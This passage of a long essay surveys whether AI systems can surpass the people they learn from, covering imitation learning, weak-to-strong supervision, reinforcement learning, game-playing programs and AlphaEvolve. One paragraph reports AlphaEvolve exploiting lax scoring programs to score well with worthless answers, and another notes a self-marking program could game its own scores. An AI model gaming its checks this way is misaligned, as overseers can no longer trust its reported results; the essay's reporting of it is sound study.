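where *R*₁ is the first teacher's expected score, and so on. An average is never larger than the largest number in it. If three players score 30, 40 and 50, a model that copies them exactly will score 40. Under these conditions the maker's limit is a theorem.

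Choosing the most likely move changes the result because it works like a majority vote. Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 40 percent of the time and otherwise picks evenly among six others, choosing each 10 percent of the time. A model that copies the players exactly also finds the best move 40 percent of the time. At temperature 0.5, the model finds it 73 percent of the time, and if it always takes the most common move, it finds the best move every time.

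Now suppose the players share a misconception and choose the same wrong move 50 percent of the time. They still find the best move 40 percent of the time, and the remaining 10 percent of their choices are scattered. A learner that copies them exactly still scores 40 percent, but one that always takes their most common move scores zero. Such a vote removes mistakes that differ from player to player, but when the most common move is a mistake, the learner makes it every time.

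The first example doesn't require more than one player. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a model can beat a single teacher whose moves are correct except for random slips. Such a model plays no better than its teacher does when it makes no slips. The vote goes a little further, because it can combine good moves from many people's games into a game that none of them ever played. But in the simple example it can't find a move that none of them would have considered. The result is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the records already contained the information about which move was best.

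### What made the chess models better

The researchers checked whether low temperature helped in the way the theory predicts. They took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played near temperature zero, and for every move drew 100 alternatives from the same model at temperature 1. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after each move. Lowering the temperature raised this chance by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. It also raised the share of moves that Stockfish ranked best from 23 to 30 percent. This fits how weak players may play sensibly for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder. If they blunder in different ways, the vote removes most of their blunders.

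A literal vote is possible only near the start of a game, though. After about 15 moves, most positions have never occurred before, so there are no earlier choices to count. The model has to treat a new position like similar ones it has seen, so part of its success must come from recognising the similarity. The theory avoids this difficulty by assuming that every teacher has an answer for every position.

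Zhang and colleagues suggest that ChessFormer 1500 did not improve on its teachers because those teachers' moves were less varied. They think a player rated 1000 can be treated as a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 cannot be treated as a player rated 2000 who does the same. They measured how varied players' moves were in positions that occurred more than 100 times, and found the least variety in the games capped at 1500 and the most in those capped at 1000. This supports their explanation, but with only three models it is hard to rule out others. Two models stopped at about 1500 and the third did not pass it, so 1500 may simply be about the highest rating a network of this size can reach without being given the board position.

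The researchers rightly warn that removing errors is no evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert could not devise. Whether their result refutes the maker's limit therefore depends on how the limit is worded. ChessFormer 1000 refutes the claim that a machine cannot play better than the people it learned from, but the experiment doesn't test whether a machine can think of something those people could not have thought of.

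### Specialists who know different things

The theorem about exact copying assumes that every teacher contributes equally on every question, but lawyers write more about law and doctors more about medicine. Suppose a lawyer answers 90 percent of legal questions correctly and 30 percent of medical ones, and a doctor does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60 percent. If they write equally about both subjects, a model that copies them exactly will also score 60 percent. But if 80 percent of the writing on each subject comes from the person who knows it, the model will score 78 percent, without voting or low-temperature sampling. If 80 percent comes from the other person instead, it will score 42 percent.

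Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this *skill selection*. They give a condition for it with two experts, *a* and *b*. Let *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ be how well each does on a question, and *g*ₐ and *g*ᵦ the share of the writing on that question that comes from each. Exact copying can beat both experts only if, on average over the test,

(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)(*g*ₐ − *g*ᵦ) > 0.

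This works only if people who know more about a question tend to write more about it. Abreu and colleagues distinguish it from *skill denoising*, in which a vote removes scattered errors, and from *skill generalization*, in which a model combines what different people know to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

The researchers tested all of these with a knowledge graph, a network of facts that each link two things, such as a person and a birthplace. They used the structure of a real graph but replaced the names with invented ones, so that no model could already know the answers. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs of simple sentences about the parts of the graph they were given. The researchers then trained language models on these paragraphs and asked the models to complete facts.

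In the denoising experiment, each expert had a mixture of true and false beliefs, and each expert's false beliefs were independent of the others'. When every expert was right about only 20 percent of the facts, a model trained on 100 of them got more than 80 percent right at low temperature, but did only about as well as a single expert at temperature 1. The total amount of text stayed the same however many experts there were, so the improvement came from having different experts.

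To test selection, the researchers divided the graph into 5,000 areas and varied how closely the experts kept to what they knew. Even when each expert knew only 1 percent of the facts, a model could reach nearly perfect accuracy if there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about their own areas. Accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about other areas. Real expertise is less neatly divided, and some people who write confidently about medicine are not doctors. But the principle explains why one model can discuss both contract law and kidney disease better than most lawyers or doctors could.

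Generalization was harder. Suppose one expert knows where Anna was born and another knows who founded that town. Neither can say who founded Anna's birthplace, but someone who has read both could work it out. The researchers trained a model with a billion weights on separate facts and on 80,000 combined facts, each of which a single expert could have supplied. They then tested it on combinations that required facts from two experts' areas. It got 34 percent right, compared with 20 percent for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type. The model had learned nearly all the separate facts, so most of its errors came from failing to combine them.

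Adding more examples of combined facts steadily raised the score. Rewording the paragraphs about separate facts raised it a little, to 37 percent, while rewording the combined facts made no difference. Letting the model write down the intermediate step, the name of the town, raised the score to more than 60 percent. Once the model has written the name, it only has to recall one fact at a time, and at least one expert knows each fact.

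Of the three routes, generalization bears most directly on the idea that a machine can't know more than the people it learned from, because here no teacher knew the answer. But a diligent reader of the same paragraphs could have answered every question. Abreu and colleagues also say their scheme leaves out the *discovery* of skills that are not in the sources in any form.

### A strong student with a weak teacher

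The simulated experts and weak chess players taught their students nearly everything the students knew about the subject. In another kind of experiment, the student already knows a great deal. OpenAI researchers expected that people would have to supervise machines cleverer than themselves, and began this work to study the problem before such machines existed. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small language model to stand in for the human supervisor and a large one for the superhuman machine.

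Their procedure has three steps.

1. Train a small model on correct answers to some task. This is the weak teacher.
2. Let the teacher answer new questions, mistakes and all, and train a large model on its answers. This is the student.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done. Its score is the ceiling.

Burns and colleagues then calculate how much of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling the student recovered. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the formula as

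performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Suppose the teacher scores 60, the student scores 72, and the ceiling, which is the student's score when trained on correct answers, is 80. The student has recovered 12 of a possible 20 points, a fraction of 0.6. The fraction is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and 1 if it reaches the ceiling.

The students nearly always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts. On 22 standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40 percent when they were only slightly larger than their teachers and almost nothing when the teacher was very small. The hardest task was predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, where students usually recovered about 10 percent.

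A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would recover none of the performance gap. Burns and colleagues found that students did copy some of their teachers' mistakes, though larger students copied fewer. When a student was much stronger than its teacher, it often improved for a while and then got worse as it learned the teacher's mistakes. The researchers therefore changed the training to make the student more confident in its own answers, even where the teacher disagreed. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent.

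A student can gain from trusting itself only if it already knows something. The large models had been trained on a vast amount of human text before the experiment, and Burns and colleagues say the teacher's job was to draw out what they already knew, not to teach them anything new. Similarly, a native French speaker taking a grammar course from a teacher who makes mistakes might learn from the exercises what kind of answer he wants, and then give better answers than his.

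In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this earlier training matters. The developers of two open models, Pythia and OLMo, had saved copies at many points during training. Yao and colleagues used 154 copies of one model and 317 of the other as students, with weaker models from the same families as teachers. They trained only a simple layer on top of each student's fixed network, so the teacher's answers could change how the student used its knowledge but not the knowledge itself. The students had to judge which answers were more helpful or more harmless.

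The earliest copies, roughly the first 15 in the Pythia series, did worse than their teachers. Later copies overtook their teachers, then their scores levelled off and fluctuated. The best students tended to be those in which a simple test could already detect the relevant distinction in the network's internal activity. These results cover only two kinds of judgement, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that other theorists have shown that students can beat weak teachers without earlier training in some special cases. But in the language models they tested, the teacher's answers were of little use until the student had learned enough from other training.

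*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that limits on the student still depend on how accurate the teacher is and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its teacher by at least the amount they disagree. Even without those assumptions, a student must disagree with its teacher to outperform it, since a student that always agrees will make all the same mistakes. *CritICL* (2026) reports that small and large models from one family can fail in the same ways, and suggests that their shared design and training may be the reason. If so, a larger student may be least able to correct the mistakes that its whole family makes.

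Weak-to-strong generalization shows that a supervisor need not be as clever as the system it supervises. But it is weaker evidence than its name suggests that a machine can be cleverer than its makers, because the weak teacher was not the student's only maker. The student had also learned from millions of people, many of whom could have answered the questions correctly. Burns and colleagues mention this, and warn that superhuman knowledge might be harder to draw out because no person has written it down.

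### Does reinforcement learning add anything?

Reinforcement learning should be able to take a model beyond its examples, because a verifier can reward a good answer that no person ever wrote. Many researchers thought this explained why language models had become so much better at mathematics and programming. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current training mostly makes models better at finding answers they could already find.

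They compared models before and after reinforcement learning using a measure called pass@*k*, the proportion of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it within *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A model with a 1 percent chance of success on each attempt will look incapable on a normal test, but it has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

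Suppose a base model solves problem A on 10 percent of attempts and problem B on 5 percent. After reinforcement learning, it solves A on 90 percent of attempts but never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 7.5 percent to 45 percent. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained models were ahead on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. The researchers read some of the solutions to check whether the base models were just guessing. For 24 of 25 very hard problems that a base model had answered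 correctly in one set, at least one of its solutions used valid reasoning. The base model also gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, though this check used only two problems.

A verifier can't reward an answer the model never gives. Ashby's combination lock poses the same problem, because it gives no sign of progress until every dial is right. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes tests of four training methods on a task the starting model never solved. All four failed completely, even though two were designed to give credit for intermediate steps and ran for about five times as long. All four succeeded on a version the starting model solved about 20 percent of the time.

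Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods and left open whether much more training would change it. They found that a different method, *distillation*, did extend what a model could solve. In distillation, a model learns from solutions that a stronger model has written, so this finding doesn't show that machines can outdo their teachers.

### The replies

One reply was ProRL, an experiment with much longer reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), it steadily extended what a model could solve on some hard programming problems and unfamiliar tasks, but stopped making progress on others. *AuXSpec* (2026) gives a clearer example, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program should do. The trained model solved more problems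 than its starting model at every number of attempts up to 256, when it had solved 96 percent and the starting model 86 percent. It solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed only one that the starting model solved. The gap was still narrowing at 256 attempts, though some narrowing was inevitable once the trained model had almost no problems left to solve.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, think that a fall in pass@256, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 256 attempts, can hide real gains. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model typically gets about eight attempts at each problem. If it succeeds even once, it would very probably succeed at least once in 256, so further practice on that problem can hardly raise pass@256. But the practice narrows the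 range of solutions the model favours, and the model may lose others that it needs for other problems. In one run, between the fifth and twentieth passes through the problems, success on the first attempt rose from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

Chen and colleagues then looked at individual problems. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, although the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Some of the newly solved problems may only have become easier, because a problem that the base model solves once in a thousand attempts has a 77 percent chance of going unsolved in 256. Their other experiment is better evidence. They trained the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, and its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above that of the base model.

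*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for three families of models. Its method has a teacher guide a model on problems at or beyond the edge of what it can solve, then uses reinforcement learning to make the new approach reliable. This is a sensible way to train a model on problems where it would otherwise never be rewarded, but the teacher deserves some of the credit for the gains.

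*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that could reconcile these results. The researchers first trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, some common and others rare, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. Practice on the common digits made the network more reliable at what it already did well but narrowed the range of images it could recognise. When it practised on the rare digits, that range grew at first, but eventually the network began to forget the common ones. They also found that hard problems did most to extend what a language model could solve, but too much practice on them made it worse at easy ones.

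If Nguyen and colleagues are right, the result depends on how much a model already knows and could forget. A base model trained on a great deal of school mathematics may forget roughly as much as it learns, so its total ability hardly changes or even falls. On an unfamiliar kind of task, the model has little to forget, so the gains become visible. This fits ProRL's success on unfamiliar tasks and makes the disagreement with Yue and colleagues smaller than the papers' titles suggest.

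Studies of the networks' internal activity have not settled the dispute. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning changes which answers a model gives but not how it represents arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 patterns of internal activity that had no detectable connection with reasoning early in training and a clear one by the end. Both could be right, because a network might acquire a few new ways of reasoning and still represent arithmetic errors as it did before.

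### How many attempts count as an ability

Saying that an answer was "already in" a base model has a definite meaning only if we specify how many attempts the model gets. Language models normally give some probability, however tiny, to every sequence of characters. With enough attempts, a base model would write out every proof of a given length, including proofs that no mathematician has found. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even characters drawn at random would eventually spell a correct solution, so they use numbers of attempts that people could realistically run.

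Whether reinforcement learning counts as giving a model a new ability can depend on how many attempts the base model is allowed. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, and training raises this to one in two. If the base model is allowed 256 attempts, it has about one chance in 4,000 of solving the problem, so the training counts as adding an ability. It no longer does if the limit is ten million attempts, because the base model would almost certainly solve the problem within them.

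If training can only make a model reliable at what it could already do in a few hundred attempts, its progress will stop at that level, and developers will need another source of new ideas. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the trained models' success rate on a first attempt was still more than 40 percentage points below the base model's success rate in 256 attempts. But these models had at most 32 billion weights and their training runs were fairly short, so the experiments can't show how far much longer training would take a model.

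Even if reinforcement learning only brings out what a base model could already do, the trained model may still be cleverer, because cleverness includes selecting the right answer. Ashby's molecules of air spell out true equations, but they don't select them from the false ones. Pass@256 doesn't measure selection either, since it counts a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts is correct. Someone who needs a program and has good tests for it can run all 256 attempts and keep the one that works, but a patient who gets 256 diagnoses, one of them correct, still doesn't know what is wrong with him.

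## The record in games, mathematics and research

In 1959 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported that a checkers program he had written in his spare time could learn to play better than he did. By his account, it needed only eight to ten hours of play. His paper gives no score for a match between them, but American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* reports that the program began to beat him quite early on.

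Beating Samuel did not make it a great player. After 28 practice games it was better than average, and Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, admitted years later that it still could not outplay the masters. Its fame ran ahead of its skill. In 1962 it won a game against a well-known player, Robert Nealey. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* describes how people came to believe, wrongly, that computers had solved checkers, so researchers moved on to chess and largely ignored the simpler game for over 25 years. (Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at that university, did solve it in 2007. If neither side makes a mistake, the game is a draw.)

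### How the checkers program learned

Samuel's program looked ahead as a classic chess program does, usually for three moves and for longer when a capture was coming. It scored the positions it reached with a sum of the form

score = *P* + *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*f*₁₆,

where *P* is the advantage in pieces, each *f* measures some other feature of the position, such as control of the centre, and each *w* is the weight that the program gives to that feature. Samuel wrote a list of 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time. He did not tell it how much each one mattered, or even whether it was good or bad to have.

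The program set the weights by comparing its scores with later ones. Suppose it scored a position at 2, then a move later looked ahead from the new position and got a score of 6. The later score was usually more reliable, because looking ahead reveals captures that scoring the current board alone would miss. The program therefore treated the earlier score as too low, giving more weight to the features that had counted in the position's favour and less to those that had counted against it. If the later score was lower, it did the opposite. When a feature kept proving useless, the program replaced it with one from the reserve list.

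Samuel pointed out that a program marking its own work could make its scores agree perfectly by counting the squares on the board, a number that never changes and has nothing to do with who is winning. He prevented this by fixing the value of *P* himself.

He also had the program play against itself, as two players called Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost several times, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, a crude way to escape a set of weights that no small change could improve.

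Alpha played the first seven games extremely badly. After another seven, some fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable". In a later series, the program treated many advantages as drawbacks until it corrected these errors after 13 or 14 games. After 28 games it played a good middle game but still could not win with two kings against one in a corner.

Samuel tried a second method, in which the program stored positions and their scores. If a three-move search reaches a stored position whose score came from another three-move search, the program has in effect looked six moves ahead. With about 53,000 stored positions, it opened well and avoided most traps near the end, but it remained a rather good novice. Samuel estimated that it would need at least twenty times as many positions to improve its middle game.

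Samuel's program that adjusted its weights comes close to Ashby's chess-player, because he gave it a way of learning and it acquired its judgement from games. But Samuel also supplied the features. He deliberately gave it no standard openings, and he could not give it some of the ideas that experts seemed to use because he could not define them. He found one of the features more or less by accident, and it had no connection with ordinary checkers wisdom.

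### Samuel's quarrel with Wiener

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) used the checkers program to argue against the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that was not put into it. He held that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". People who had played against such programs told him the programs showed originality in their tactics and in the weights they gave to different features.

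Wiener was concerned with control as much as with cleverness. A machine no more intelligent than we are may still act so fast that we understand what it did only after the damage is done. Learning makes this worse, because the designer no longer knows many of the steps the machine takes to reach its conclusions.

Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In the passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine has no will and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

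The claim is odd coming from a man whose own program could beat him, but his examples suggest that he was thinking about purposes, and his program supports the claim about those. If he had reversed the sign of *P*, the program would have played to lose its pieces and got better at it with practice. Nothing in the program could have rejected the change. Its goal was to win, so far as it had any goal, because he had programmed it that way.

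Samuel did not know the weights, and the machine had to correct the signs it started with. The weights did follow from his rules and the rules of checkers, but only in the way that perfect chess follows from the rules of chess. As Turing had pointed out, knowing the rules does not mean knowing what follows from them. So Samuel's sentence is right about where the machine's goal came from but wrong about its skill.

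Wiener largely agreed with Samuel that people set a machine's goals. He imagined a machine that learns to fight from a war game and then wins on points while sacrificing everything the country cares about. He was alarmed that people would have chosen how the points were scored, whereas Samuel thought this cleared the machine of blame. More than twenty years later, in drafts of a comment on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) still complained of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and of people who blame the computer for man's failings. Yet Samuel was never defending a limit on what machines could do, and in the same drafts he predicted that computers would take over many tasks Wiener had thought beyond them.

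### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Garry Kasparov recalls playing 32 chess computers at once in 1985 and beating all of them. In 1997 he lost to Deep Blue. He calls its victory a human achievement by the IBM team and says the machine was intelligent only in the way an alarm clock is.

Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and judged them by features that people had chosen. Its builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, report in *Deep Blue* (2002) that there were about 8,000 of these features and that the team set many of the weights by hand. Grandmasters helped to prepare its openings. Samuel's checkers program ran on a tiny computer and played endgames poorly, but it had learned more of its own judgement about positions than Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion.

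Nobody could build a good Go program in the same way. A Go player often has about 250 legal moves, so a program can't look far ahead by trying them all, and experts could not say in general terms what makes a position good. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to judge positions from examples and practice. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, first trained a network on 30 million positions from strong amateurs' games, until it could predict the human move 57 percent of the time. They then improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself. A second network learned from such games to estimate who was winning, and a search used both networks to choose which sequences of moves to examine.

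In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. Its most famous move, in the second game, was one no professional expected. DeepMind's researchers found that the network trained on amateurs' games gave the move about one chance in ten thousand, so a program that only imitated those amateurs would hardly ever have played it. AlphaGo chose it because its search and its own practice outweighed what the human examples suggested.

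### Learning Go without human games

A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it the rules, a network with random weights and a procedure for improving the weights (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017).

1. The network looks at a position and gives two outputs, a probability for every legal move and an estimate of who will win. At first both are worthless.
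2. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 short searches from the position. The network's outputs guide these, so the program spends more of them on moves that look promising, and it changes its mind if a promising move turns out badly.
3. It chooses a move according to how many searches each one received. Then it does the same for the other side, until the game ends.
4. The rules decide who has won.
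5. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the results of the searches, and its estimate comes closer to the actual result of the game.
6. If the new network beats the old one in at least 55 percent of a set of test games, it takes over, and the program begins again at step 1.

In the fifth step, training reduces the quantity

(*z* − *v*)² − (π₁ log *p*₁ + π₂ log *p*₂ + …),

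together with a small penalty that discourages very large weights. Here *z* is the result of the game, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and *v* is the network's estimate of it. Each *p* is the probability that the network gave to a move, and each π is the share of the searches that the move received. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10 percent, but 800 of the 1,600 searches end up examining it. Training then pushes the network towards 50 percent. The next time a similar position occurs, the network suggests at once what it previously had to search for, so its search can start from a better guess and find something better still.

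AlphaGo Zero used Samuel's basic idea of training a quick judgement to agree with a slower one and replacing an old player with an improved one. Unlike Samuel's program, it had no list of features to choose from, and it learned from the results of finished games. Its first network played at random, so this case also avoids the dispute about whether reinforcement learning merely brings out what a base model could already do.

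After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero played 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and won them all. The losing program had learned from records of human games and then from its own games, though Haselager describes it as based on human feedback. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat a much stronger version of AlphaGo by 89 games to 11. That opponent had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals. AlphaGo Zero's rating comes from matches against programs, but there is little doubt that it was better than any person.

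The 100 to 0 result does not prove that human examples held the older program back, because the newer one also had a better network. The researchers therefore trained an identical network on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within a day.

Human players had evidently got a good deal right, though, because AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences they had worked out over centuries. It used these for a while, then turned more often to some that professionals had not played.

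### Teaching grandmasters what the machine had learned

Chess players have long been learning from computers. Kasparov describes children who grow up with a top-level opponent at home and judge a move by whether it works, however ugly it looks. Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster at fifteen in 1958, and his record as the youngest lasted until 1991. Others broke the record twenty times in the next two decades. Strong programs and databases of old games both contributed to this.

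Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether people can learn ideas from a superhuman program. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, they studied AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that taught itself chess as well as Go. They searched the network's internal activity for patterns that corresponded to a plan or idea. To select ideas that might be new, they compared positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from human games and kept the patterns more characteristic of AlphaZero's. They then trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each idea and dropped the ideas it could not learn.

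Four grandmasters first tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated these ideas, then studied AlphaZero's choices in the same positions, and finally tried new positions of the same kinds. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

Four players is a very small group, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the puzzles. But grandmasters have spent their lives studying chess, so any improvement after so little instruction is striking. The result gives some support to Deutsch's view that people can understand anything that anyone could explain. It can't settle his disagreement with Bostrom, because the researchers had thrown out the ideas that were hard to teach. The grandmasters also didn't become as good as AlphaZero. They learned a few of its ideas, and a person who can follow an idea when somebody points it out may still fail to think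 of it during a game.

### Problems that nobody had solved

A machine can beat the best person at a game without producing any knowledge we wanted. Research problems are a harder test in one respect, because no expert already has the answer and there is no opponent whose weakness might make the machine look better than it is.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the shapes of proteins largely by imitation rather than self-play, using shapes that laboratories had already worked out. Proteins are chains that fold into complicated shapes, and biologists had tried for fifty years to predict the shape from the order of the links. Every two years, a competition called CASP tests such predictions on proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet announced. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable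 with a laboratory measurement. A system that learns from measurements rather than from experts' guesses does not inherit the experts' misjudgements, though it may inherit errors in the measurements.

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for new solutions by writing programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that begins with a person supplying a starting program and another program to score the results. AlphaEvolve shows some of its better attempts so far, with their scores, to a language model, which suggests changes to the code. It then runs the changed program, scores the output, stores the promising versions and repeats the process. Most suggestions fail, but this matters little if the scoring is quick and reliable.

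One of AlphaEvolve's results concerns the kissing number, the largest number of equal balls that can touch another ball of the same size without overlapping. On a table, six equal coins fit around a seventh. In ordinary space the answer is 12, which mathematicians didn't prove until the twentieth century. Nobody knows the answer in eleven dimensions, but AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 balls, one more than the previous best.

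One extra ball is a small advance, but it is easy to verify. Anyone can use the coordinates of the 593 balls to check that each touches the central one and that none of the 175,528 pairs overlap. They don't have to trust the language model or understand how the program found the arrangement.

The kissing number, where AlphaEvolve succeeded, was one of more than 50 mathematical problems the researchers tried. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about three quarters of them, improved on it in about a fifth, and did worse in the few that remained. That is a strong record, because it was being compared with the best result anyone in the world had achieved on each problem.

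### Whether surpassing people requires a verifier

Samuel chose checkers because it had a definite goal, known rules and some intermediate sign of progress, and he regretted that many economically important problems lack these features. Most of the successes since then have come from tasks like his. A game of Go has a winner, a calculation can show whether the balls overlap, and a laboratory can measure a protein.

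It is dangerous to rely on a score that doesn't measure exactly what one wants. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found that it was good at exploiting flaws in the scoring. If a scoring program was too forgiving about small numerical errors, AlphaEvolve would find a worthless answer that used those errors to score well. The researchers had to tighten the scoring before they could trust the results.

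Proof checkers don't have this weakness in the same form. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program then confirms that every step follows. But it can't confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem, that the result is new, or that it matters. A mistake about novelty caused some embarrassment in October 2025, when an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the answers in published papers. Bloom found this useful, and a perfect proof checker would have approved every proof, but GPT-5 had not surpassed any mathematician.

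Research also involves choices that no program can score when they are made, such as which question to ask, whether an experiment answers it, and whether a surprising result is probably a mistake. An agent can write code that runs and passes every test, and a specialist may still reject the conclusion because it rests on the wrong comparison. Researchers learn this judgement slowly, from supervisors, referees and failed experiments.

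That is a reason to expect slower progress where there is no verifier, but it does not show that a machine needs one to surpass people. ChessFormer 1000 outplayed its teachers without receiving a reward for winning. People become better historians and better judges of research without an automatic score, so their experience must contain something to learn from.

The record is also hard to interpret because showing that a machine has surpassed the best people requires some way to tell that its answer is better than theirs. If a machine wrote a better account of the causes of the First World War than any historian could, historians might well think it worse, and they would have no match result to show them they were wrong. Victories therefore appear first, and most clearly, in tasks where results can be checked, partly because machines learn faster there and partly because we might not recognise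 a victory elsewhere. It is hard to say how much each of these contributes.

### Brute force

Kasparov complained in 2010 that chess programs were all still sifting through millions of positions, as they had since the 1960s, and that nobody was trying to build one that learned the game as a person does. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself, though that is hardly how a person learns. *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm that Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports a 1,000-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, then the strongest conventional program. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's roughly 60 million.

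Counting positions exaggerates the contrast, because AlphaZero did far more arithmetic on each one. But it used that arithmetic to judge the position, and Kasparov says that in human chess, evaluating a few moves correctly matters more than searching deeper. By that standard AlphaZero, which examined a thousandth as many positions, played more like a human.

The largest AlphaGo Zero network had a rating of 3,055 when it chose moves without looking ahead. The first version of AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none in 2015, was rated 3,144 with search. By the usual formula, the newer network would win nearly four games in ten against it. With its own search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, more than 2,000 points above the network alone.

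AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games in its 40 days of training, about a hundred times as many as a person would play in 80 years at ten games a day. A sceptic could say that it only replaced brute force during play with brute force during training. If learning efficiently is part of intelligence, people are well ahead of it. This is a good objection to how the machine learns, but it does not show that the machine lacks judgement once it has learned, just as long hours of practice do not show that a concert pianist lacks skill.

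Even if all of it were brute force, that would not rescue the maker's limit, which covers victories by calculation too.

### Whose achievement it is

The other objection is that the machine has only borrowed from us. Grandmasters helped develop Deep Blue, AlphaGo learned from amateurs' games, and AlphaEvolve depends on a language model trained on a great deal of mathematics. Kasparov describes a case in which people also borrowed from machines. An online chess tournament in 2005 allowed any combination of people and computers to enter. Several teams of strong grandmasters took part, as did Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, but two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won. They were good at directing their computers to the positions that needed a closer look, and it makes no sense to credit the win to the amateurs or the computers alone.

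The objection is weak for AlphaGo Zero. People contributed the rules, the network design and the learning procedure. These are considerable achievements in computer science and mathematics, but they contain almost nothing about how to play Go well. When the researchers gave the same network centuries of human knowledge about Go, in the form of game records, it ended up weaker.

AlphaEvolve depends on people much more. Without human mathematics, its language model could not produce sensible suggestions, and without a scoring program written by people, it could not separate the good suggestions from the bad. There is a case for sharing the credit very widely. But mathematicians also learn nearly everything they know from other people, and we still say that one of them proved a theorem the others could not.

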